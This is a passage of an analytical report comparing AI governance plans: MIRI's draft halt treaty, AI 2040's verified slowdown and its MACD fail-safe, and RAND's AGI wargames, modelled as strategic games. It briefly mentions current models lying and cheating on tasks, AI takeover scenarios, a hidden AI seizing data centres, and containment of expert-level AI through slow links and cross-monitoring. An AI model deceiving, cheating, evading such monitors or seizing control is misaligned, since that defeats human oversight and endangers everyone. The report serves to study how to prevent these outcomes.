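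Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors could measure a site's power use, rerun some of its computations to check the owner's declarations, or install slow network cables that allow chips to run a finished model but not train a large one. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate all these clusters, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones.

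The coalition would also monitor chip factories. This is easier than it sounds, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

Limits on computation aren't enough if algorithms keep improving, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they are employed, and work inside former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, few enough to monitor.

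Countries outside the coalition would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. In a post on such countries, MIRI adds incentives to join, such as access to the coalition's computers, and penalties for staying out, such as import bans on AI services. Any country, member or not, that moved towards superintelligence would first face sanctions. If those failed, any member could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

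### The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Scher and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a game, but it depends on four premises:

1. Superintelligence built in the foreseeable future would probably kill everyone, whoever built it.
2. A state that knows this gains nothing by building it.
3. Such a state may still doubt whether its rivals know this, or whether they are holding back.
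4. Inspections can remove enough of that doubt.

If all four are true, informed states will stop and have no reason to start again. This is the logic of an assurance game.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Scher and colleagues support it by pointing out that training produces billions of numbers that no one can read as a set of goals, and that current models lie and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. People can survive these failures, but might not survive a similar one in a superintelligent system. This is a good argument that the danger is serious, but it doesn't establish that extinction is nearly certain. The paper itself reports that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

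The Norland example shows how much the risk of losing control matters. Winning is worth 10, losing −6 and a loss of control −40. When the risk is 30%, Norland needs to be 53% sure that Estmark will hold back. When it is 99%, Norland needs to be only about 0.2% sure, because a mutual halt is worth 0 and its expected payoff is otherwise about −40.

If catastrophe were certain, Norland wouldn't need to trust Estmark. If Estmark started a race, Norland would gain nothing by joining, since everyone would die either way. Its only useful response would be to stop Estmark. Inspections would then matter because they show a state when to intervene, whereas in an ordinary assurance game they show whether it can safely hold back.

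### Where the argument fails

A state that thinks the danger is small stands to gain from building superintelligence. At a 10% risk, racing alone is worth 5 to Norland and a mutual halt is worth 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if inspections proved that Estmark had stopped, Norland would still want to cheat.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. In this model, a 10% chance is enough only if a government considers a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. That isn't an extreme view of human extinction, but a government might also count the diseases that superintelligence could cure as a benefit of winning, or might not believe the 10% figure.

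A state may also believe that superintelligence is usually deadly but that it could control its own. Suppose Norland puts the risk at 5% if it builds the system and 95% if Estmark does. Racing alone is then worth 7.5 to Norland, a mutual halt 0, a mutual race −15.4 and holding back alone −38.3. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but a much more dangerous one. If Estmark is racing, Norland gains 22.9 by joining in, compared with 7.2 when it puts the risk at 10% whichever state builds the system. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore speed up a race if each government applies them only to the other's project.

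*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that readers may dispute its assumption that no one wins a race. It argues that a Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad as an American one, because both would probably be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. A government that rejected this argument could still welcome an enforceable halt, since Norland prefers 0 to −15.4, but it would have to expect penalties for cheating.

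### Whether the treaty is built for an assurance game

Much of the draft treaty is meant to reassure its members. The United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The proposed path to the treaty starts with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, steps that suit states that would like to stop but don't yet trust each other.

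The penalties suit a different game, in which restraint isn't in every state's interest. Otherwise, the treaty wouldn't need to authorise air strikes or make withdrawal so hard. To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the real incentives from the ones leaders might see. They call the incentives to cheat "apparent (illusory)" and say force must be available against anyone who wrongly thinks a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. In their view, nobody actually gains by cheating, but some players will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The penalties are consistent with this argument because a treaty has to deal with the choices those players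 make, but they also mean the treaty can't rely on the assurance argument alone.

MIRI gives further reasons to expect cheating. An AI company would keep the profits if its system worked but couldn't pay for the damage if everyone died, so it would lobby its government to stay out of the treaty. A state that thought it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it might "dash for the finish line". Other members might then abandon the treaty and race too, which would make sense only if they thought they had some chance of controlling the result.

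Suppose Norland puts the risk at 10% and would lose AI infrastructure worth 10 if the coalition stopped it from cheating. Cheating is worth 5 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, so Norland should comply if it thinks the coalition has more than a one in three chance of stopping it. If Norland is confident of controlling its own system, that threshold rises to 43%. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter cheating, but one successful violation could cause a catastrophe.

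The draft's enforcement is weakest against its two most powerful members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus in the Executive Council, and the text makes no exception for the country under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The other would then have to rely on its spies, the information it already received and the threat of force. This is close to MAIM, though both sides would know much more about each other's data centres.

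The draft treaty also has MAIM's problem of mistaken attacks, which gets worse as leaders become more afraid. If Norland would lose 10 by attacking and 40 if a rival built superintelligence, attacking is worthwhile once Norland is more than 25% sure that it faces such a project. The draft tries to slow things down by requiring a suspected state to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but this helps only if the accuser thinks it can safely wait.

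In another MIRI post, Abecassis compares the coalition to a military alliance of former enemies, citing cases in which rivals joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits the assurance argument well, but such an alliance depends on its members continuing to agree about the threat.

### Hidden chips and secret projects

MIRI guesses that governments would fail to find between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. It hopes this would be too few to matter, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. But by the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s working together could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. At that rate, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about 23 days.

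The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make them much less useful. A cheater could try to train one model across many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. The paper says a cheater could disguise the network traffic, but inspecting one site might expose the rest. The greater danger is a state that hides one large cluster before the treaty begins, because its own police would be in charge of searching for it.

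The research ban is harder to check. MIRI admits it doesn't yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. Limits on chips would help only a little, because researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI expects that monitoring researchers would help more. It guesses that if the 500 best researchers stopped this work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate.

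MIRI wrote the draft treaty in November 2025, when it thought AI systems were not yet driving AI research. The estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic suggests this is changing. Since the draft lets people keep running existing models, a state could use them for secret research without training anything new. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and said the treaty would then have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive inspections. An agreement signed today would probably need such controls from the start.

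### How long a halt could last

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by as much as about two years of ordinary progress would have. In December 2025, MIRI reported that the computation needed to catch up with existing models might be falling 60-fold a year.

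The table shows how long it would take for the computation a model needs to fall from today's 10²⁴ operations to 10²², an amount anyone could use without approval. The last column applies MIRI's guess about the 500 researchers.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | At the present rate of progress | At a third of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

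Even the slowest case is short compared with a moratorium of several decades. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They therefore see the research ban as essential, although it is the least developed part of their plan.

They also answer that further discoveries may become harder to make, especially without large experiments. The coalition could also limit chip production, or dismantle chips and factories so that a state leaving the treaty would need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft doesn't go that far, because doing so would mean giving up the benefits of existing AI.

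Treaties can also fail for political reasons. A halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 26% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 60% chance within thirty. A later collapse would be more dangerous because states would return to the race with cheaper methods. *AI 2040* has a shorter slowdown partly for fear of such a collapse. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce AI risk substantially, but they don't want to depend on solving alignment that quickly.

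They also write that during a long halt, a government that suspects a secret project may have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence itself. Someone who accepted the first premise of their argument would never choose to build it. Since they expect leaders to consider it, this is more evidence that the treaty has to work for people who don't fully share that premise.

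### From light regulation to an off switch

In April 2026, MIRI still described government policy as Light-Touch, with most decisions left to the companies. Governments could start building an off switch with steps that are modest compared with a halt, such as tracking chips, setting up hotlines and telling each other where their large data centres are.

An off switch should appeal to a government that is unsure about the danger. Suppose Norland and Estmark think there is an 80% chance that superintelligence carries no risk and a 20% chance that the risk is 50%. Racing without an off switch is worth −2.2 to each, and halting at once is worth 0. If they could wait to learn the truth and race only if it was safe, each could expect 1.6.

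That advantage depends on the warning coming in time. If superintelligence is dangerous, they need at least a 58% chance of finding out and stopping before it is too late. If the chance is lower, they would do better to halt immediately. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on such a warning, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Waiting would also spread chips more widely and give states time to build secret data centres.

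The leading state also has reason to hesitate because an off switch gives its rival some control over the leader's AI industry. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 expressing willingness to engage on global AI governance. These make early talks more plausible, but a state in a prisoner's dilemma would say it wanted a deal even if it planned to defect. Willingness to reveal the location of data centres would be better evidence. Chip tracking and hotlines are therefore quite plausible, much more so than a shared power to shut down the leading companies.

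### From an off switch to a halt

A frightening accident could persuade governments to use the switch. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that people interpret evidence about AI differently, so the same accident might alarm Beijing and leave Washington calm. If the Executive Council needs both governments to agree, the less worried one can block use of the switch.

The United States could pause alone while it negotiated. Barnett and Scher think this sacrifice would show that it took the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would have perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is very little time for rivals to negotiate a treaty. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, which could give both countries time to recruit the rest of the world.

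Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI expects frightened leaders to accept very intrusive inspections and calls the result "verification at gunpoint". If leaders were that afraid, much of the treaty would be plausible. But governments would also have to stay afraid through elections, changes of leadership and years in which nothing went wrong, perhaps because the halt was working.

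### From a halt to superintelligence

The halt is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree on the methods, and a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to begin. Barnett and Scher also mention ways to make people more intelligent first, so they would be better able to solve the remaining problems.

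Success at alignment could make the treaty less stable. As researchers made superintelligence safer, each government would have more reason to build it first. The Norland game would turn from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma and then into deadlock. The two countries would therefore need to agree on who would control the final project, and how to share its benefits, while they still feared superintelligence. The draft lets leaders require progress on the problem of concentrated power before lifting the halt, but it leaves the terms to later negotiations.

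## AI 2040 and the verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project doubts that governments could keep a halt in place for decades. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, it warns that even a well-run halt could collapse within a decade or so, before researchers had learned much more about safety. Plan A instead lets AI keep improving under joint American and Chinese supervision, up to about the level of the best human experts. Those systems would then help solve alignment before the US-China deal broke down.

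### The deal from 2029 to 2040

Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that it assumes the United States always chooses wisely while every other country acts in its own interest. As Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown, which China accepts.

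The rules for the first year are crude but easy to check. All training of new models stops, though people can keep using existing ones. Companies declare their chips, starting with those that have bought the computing power of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Each country also inspects the other's data centres and installs devices that show whether anyone is training a new model. By the end of the year, most other countries have joined, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

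Research restarts in public in 2030. Companies must publish their algorithms and training methods, while customers' conversations with AI stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, an American legal publication, that this would require two kinds of data centre. Those serving customers would have connections too slow for efficient training, while research centres would log and publish everything they did.

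This openness lets rivals and outside experts spot dangerous work, and helps companies in other countries catch up. It also makes new algorithms less profitable, because competitors can copy them. The AI Futures Project sees the lower profit as an advantage because it wants progress to come mostly from larger data centres, which governments can switch off, rather than from algorithms, which nobody can recall after a leak. According to a comment on the project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would still have to come from regulators.

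From 2030 to 2035, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Even with this ceiling, real GDP rises by about 50% in 2032, and by 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 200 times as many as at the start of the deal.

In 2035 the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, because AI matches the best human experts in every field. The plan doesn't assume that these systems are trustworthy. They run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch them. Alexander writes that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan pauses before building one. During the pause, enormous numbers of expert-level systems work on alignment. By 2040 governments trust AI enough to give it control of nuclear weapons, and a careful move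 to superintelligence begins. If the AI systems say they need until 2100 to be sure the move is safe, Alexander thinks governments should wait.

MIRI's draft treaty does not specify who would control the final project. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies in many countries have reached the frontier by then, so no single project determines the outcome.

### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also sketches four other choices for the United States. The odds in the table come from five of the paper's authors. The chance of avoiding an AI takeover is Eli Lifland's estimate, which assumes that the government attempts the plan from early 2029. The games are this report's interpretation.

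| Plan | What the United States does | Game | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | Prisoner's dilemma that inspections and penalties could turn into an assurance game | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | Chicken | 8–15% | 50% |
| C | Spends part of its lead on safety | Prisoner's dilemma with an American lead | 10–20%, or 8–25% for a version with domestic regulation | 40%, or 45% with regulation |
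| D | Races at nearly full speed | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | 25–50% | 25% |
| S | Agrees an indefinite halt | Assurance game | No separate estimate | No estimate |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. In it, the president promises light regulation, and AI companies may spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. A supporter of Plan D who would welcome an enforceable deal but thinks one is impossible sees a prisoner's dilemma, while a supporter who thinks the danger is small may see deadlock.

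Under Plan C, the president tries to negotiate, but China insists on checking American compliance and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. Both governments might accept a deal if they could verify it. The leading American company pauses without a deal, until competitors catch up and companies tell the president they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still outpace China.

Plan B ranges from strict export controls to cyberattacks and missile strikes. Like MAIM, it involves sabotage, but its aim is an American lead rather than a balance. Each country escalates because it fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031, the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war. The standoff resembles a game of chicken because war is the worst outcome for both countries.

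Plan S resembles MIRI's halt, and the AI Futures Project says Plan S might be better than Plan A. China agrees to it, as a state in an assurance game would, but secret projects start in many places, so some players still want to cheat. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

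In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up an interview with him for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A.

The deal may not last until 2040. The team estimates a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the annual risk were constant, the chance over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 would be about 51%. Plan A therefore has to be judged partly by what happens if the deal fails.

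### What a covert project could achieve

In the main scenario, investigators at first cannot trace about 1% of the world's compute. Satellite images reveal half of that, and both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. Alexander is slightly more cautious, estimating that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage from them.

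That covers hidden chips worldwide. If China had 8% of the world's compute before the deal and all the missing chips were Chinese, it would be hiding almost a fifth of its own compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's compute at the start of the deal in *AI 2040*, but about a third of what China had in 2025.

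Hidden chips matter less as the legal supply of compute grows. The missing 1.5% would amount to about 4 million H100-equivalents, which would be less than 0.01% of the world's compute by 2034. A covert project would fall far behind as long as progress depended on compute and the best algorithms didn't leak. In the discussion of the announcement, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot under Plan S, where nobody else was advancing.

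A critic in the same discussion replied that Plan A gives a secret project more to exploit, because a smarter hidden AI could take over some of the huge data centres and robot factories that the deal had allowed. He thought there was a more than 70% chance that spies would expose a covert project, though he was imagining a world that had dismantled its chip industry. These are guesses, but the growth that protects the deal from hidden chips does also give a state more power if it openly breaks the deal.

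### Why a failed deal could be worse than none

In Plan A, software progress slows from about 2030, but compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that if the deal then fails, the new data centres could make an intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been in 2030.

Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of about three times as fast. The table shows both estimates applied to an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030.

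| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration at Davidson's figure | Duration at Kokotajlo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even at Kokotajlo's lower figure, governments would have little time to react. A cheater might also be able to immediately use published algorithms that the Consortium has banned.

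The AI Futures Project proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) as a safeguard in case the deal breaks down. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy its rival's new compute without bombing the rival's homeland. Both keep older chips in storage, so destroying the new compute would return the world to roughly the balance it had before the deal. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe, since Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk.

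### Working backwards from a breach

If the United States breaks the deal and China finds out, China's choice is between destroying both countries' new compute and joining the race with its compute intact. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones too, because sparing them would give China a huge advantage.

The Norland values (10 for winning, −6 for losing, −40 for a loss of control and 0 for a working deal) can show when China would carry out the threat. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning if it joins the race late. Destruction costs it 10 and leads to a slower race with the stored chips, which China has only a 10% chance of winning. (These numbers are invented.)

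| What China believes | Risk of losing control in a fast race | Risk in a slower race | Value of racing | Value of destruction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 5% | −6.5 | −16.2 | Race |
| Speed makes AI dangerous | 60% | 10% | −25.1 | −18.0 | Destroy |
| Any race is deadly | 95% | 90% | −38.1 | −46.4 | Race |
| Any race is deadly, but destruction leads to a lasting halt | 95% | No race | −38.1 | −10.0 | Destroy |

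Davidson argues that MACD is stable only if both countries firmly believe that a fast intelligence explosion carries an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. The table suggests that the victim must also think destruction would make the world much safer, either because a slower race is less dangerous or because the shock would restore the deal. If it expects the race afterwards to be almost as deadly, it gains little by destroying its own economy.

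If the risk in a slower race is 10%, China should carry out the threat only if it believes the risk in a fast race is above 41%. If the loss from destruction is 20 instead of 10, that threshold rises to 68%.

The cost could be enormous by the mid-2030s. Davidson points out that China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and companies would fight far harder to prevent this destruction. The threat doesn't necessarily weaken over time, because a faster explosion would also be more frightening, but a government would have to make an immense sacrifice in a few days.

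Davidson also points out that fear of retaliation, which keeps the peace between nuclear powers, could here stop the victim from punishing the cheater.

If the United States puts the risk at 10% in a fast race and 5% in a slower one, cheating on the deal is worth 2.1 more than keeping it if China only joins the race, and 4.0 less if China destroys the data centres. The United States should therefore keep the deal if it thinks China is at least 35% likely to carry out its threat to destroy them. If it puts the risk in a fast race above 15%, cheating is worse than keeping the deal even without the threat.

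If both governments hold the same beliefs, MACD adds nothing in this example. When the risk is low enough to make cheating worthwhile, the victim would rather race than destroy its own compute. The threat to destroy it is credible only when the risk is so high that neither government wants to cheat. This would change only if destruction lowered payoffs by less than about 4. MACD is useful when a confident government might cheat a frightened one, or when neither knows how worried the other is.

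The threat may also restrain China more than the United States. Davidson calculates that destruction would change the ratio of Chinese to American compute from about 1:2 to 1:10. If China cheated and destruction raised the American chance of winning from 20% to 50%, even an American government that thought AI fairly safe would carry out the threat if its resulting loss were less than 6.4. With the same beliefs, China would carry out the threat only if its loss were less than about 0.3.

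### Why China would sign

In the story, China worries about unemployment, social unrest and AI that nobody controls, and fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. An enforced tie would be better for China than losing.

The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will expect to lose. China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and its government may not think that a lead of a few months in AI would let the United States dominate China. A member of the AI Futures Project conceded that the case for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger of a small gap. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

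Another reader objected that China's leaders might lose power under a deal that made ordinary citizens rich. A defender of the plan replied that those leaders could lose their power or even their lives if China lost the race. That is a good reply if the leaders expect to lose the race. If they don't, they might prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect, as Friedman suggests.

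### Why Washington would give up a lead

The terms that attract China could put off Washington. In Plan A, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35%, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and China gains access to American algorithms. Friedman thinks Washington would find these concessions unacceptable, while Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Mowshowitz also thinks terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but notes that peace agreements often look impossible until governments sign them.

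In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that a lead in AI endangers the country that has it. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on its makers, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to end American democracy. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are unlikely to explode by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. These risks from AI are good reasons to give up a lead, but only for a president who believes they are real and isn't tempted by the power.

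Davidson supports a slowdown but worries that it would strengthen China. If the deal collapsed and nobody carried out MACD, China would have nearly as much compute as the United States and the same algorithms, and he considers a Chinese victory very plausible in that case. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of a Chinese victory. The threat of MACD is lopsided in a way that helps, because Washington has more reason than Beijing to destroy the new data centres if the other side cheats.

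Signing an agreement is also easier than building the monitoring system. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Friedman reports that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is not on track. An agreement in 2029 could therefore begin with declarations and a training pause, but research is much less likely to restart safely a year later.

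Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first. Regulation would give China something to inspect and copy, and it would also slow China down, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. This smaller first step makes the sequence more plausible, though a country with a narrow lead would still be taking a risk.

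### Whether MACD leaves each economy open to coercion

A country could use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a case in which China comes to depend less on AI chips than the United States does. China could then gain relative power by triggering the destruction of both countries' compute. An unstable president could also trigger it on impulse. A government that foresaw either danger might refuse to sign.

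The AI Futures Project's general defence is that Plan A would still be safer than an unregulated race. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers it an advantage that MACD hurts everyone, because no government could use it to cut off only its enemies. This feature protects small groups better than it protects a country with more to lose. If destruction would do 30 units of harm to the United States and 10 to China, China could use the threat of it in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

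The countries could reduce this danger by keeping their dependence on vulnerable data centres roughly equal, but they would then have to negotiate over the structure of their economies as well as their AI projects.

### Assurance game or chicken

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that each country could always gain power by building AI above the agreed limit. If both became more afraid, they would lower the limit, but each would still want to exceed it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fairly describes a deal without penalties if both governments think the danger is modest. Inspections and MACD can turn the dilemma into an assurance game if each government expects a large enough chance of punishment, and in the example 35% is enough.

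That works as long as everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators allow it, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban.

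In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks openness and MACD would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. He may be right, but the lack of a procedure matters more here than in most treaties, because the final penalty would destroy much of both economies.

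Such a dispute becomes a game of chicken if each government would rather back down than lose its compute. The accused country gains by insisting that its work is harmless, and the accuser gains by seeming ready to destroy all the data centres. A government that fears a fast intelligence explosion more than economic ruin would rather destroy the data centres than yield, so it isn't playing chicken. Disputes under the deal are therefore most likely to become games of chicken if leaders stop fearing AI, perhaps because the slowdown has worked for years.

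Uncertainty makes this worse, because experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project is dangerous. In the row of the table where speed makes AI dangerous, China should destroy the data centres only if it is at least 72% sure of a breach. If China waits for better evidence, it may act too late. Davidson warns that even a few days would let a cheater copy its model and algorithms elsewhere or send troops to defend its data centres. Friedman adds that a country expecting to lose its data centres has a reason to use them first.

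Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually destroy the data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but no person could stop a mistaken attack. He also suggests keeping armed forces away from data centres. But if a third power such as Europe caught up, the United States might have to trust China to destroy some European data centres.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze the supply of compute at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would be less to destroy and no sudden surge in compute if the deal failed. In the example, lowering the loss from destruction from 10 to 5 would make China's threat credible once China put the risk in a fast race above 27%, instead of 41%. But covert projects can get leaked software more easily than they can get data centres, and smaller, more efficient models may reason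 in ways that people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He would start with software because governments could add data centres later but would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built.

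## What players decided in AGI wargames

MAIM and Plan A both depend on what leaders would do in a crisis that no government has faced. Wargames let people rehearse such a crisis. Players in RAND's exercises advise an American president. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers developed mainly in Oxford and Cambridge, teams play rival governments and companies.

### How RAND's exercises work

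The Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents an office, such as the State Department, but doesn't have to imitate the person who leads it.

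The crisis has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players, who discuss options their fictional staff has prepared and recommend one to the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare several runs of the same scenario. Girven reports that they held 52 sessions using nine scenarios in one year, and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They therefore want to learn which facts officials would ask for and which capabilities those officials would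 lack.

A game like this can show what a decision depends on, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a real government would choose each option.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. In it, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

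In both turns, players had to judge a technical claim they couldn't check. China's deadline might have been unrealistic, and a company that wants public support has a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to have its own experts on frontier AI, at home and abroad, and a framework for working with the companies.

They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give the companies proprietary or even classified data.

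The sharpest disagreement was over whether to worry more about China or about AI itself. Players who played down the threat to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with China. (Here the word means an understanding between rivals, not Amodei's coalition of democracies.)

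Players also disagreed about what the first state to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The bigger the advantage they expected, the more seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. How much time they thought they had depended partly on what they thought "AGI" meant.

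In RAND's model, a disagreement of this kind can change the game. Suppose two advisers agree that the shared danger would lower the United States' payoff by 30, and that racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The first expects the loser to catch up quickly, so winning is worth only 80 more than losing. Racing alone then gains 16, less than the 30 lost to the danger, and this adviser sees an assurance game. The second expects a lasting lead, which makes winning worth 200 more than losing. Racing alone then gains 40, more than the danger takes away, and this adviser sees a prisoner's dilemma. Even if both want the same things for their country, only the first would advise the president to keep a deal that China was keeping.

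In an earlier example, Washington and Beijing disagreed about which game they were playing. In Two Moonshots, the disagreement is within the American government, so American policy could change when one adviser replaces another.

The players' advice only partly shows which game they thought they were in. China is already racing when the scenario begins, so advice to accelerate fits a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock. A wish for an understanding with China rules out deadlock. RAND could narrow this down further by asking every player what they would recommend if inspectors confirmed that China had stopped.

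### Robot Insurgency

Players in this scenario face a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In all four runs, players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
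| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI system that nobody controls | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

Players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while also working closely with it. If they wrongly blamed China, they would be threatening the country whose help they most needed. They also said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to respond more aggressively, so the pressure to act could be strongest while the evidence was still poor.

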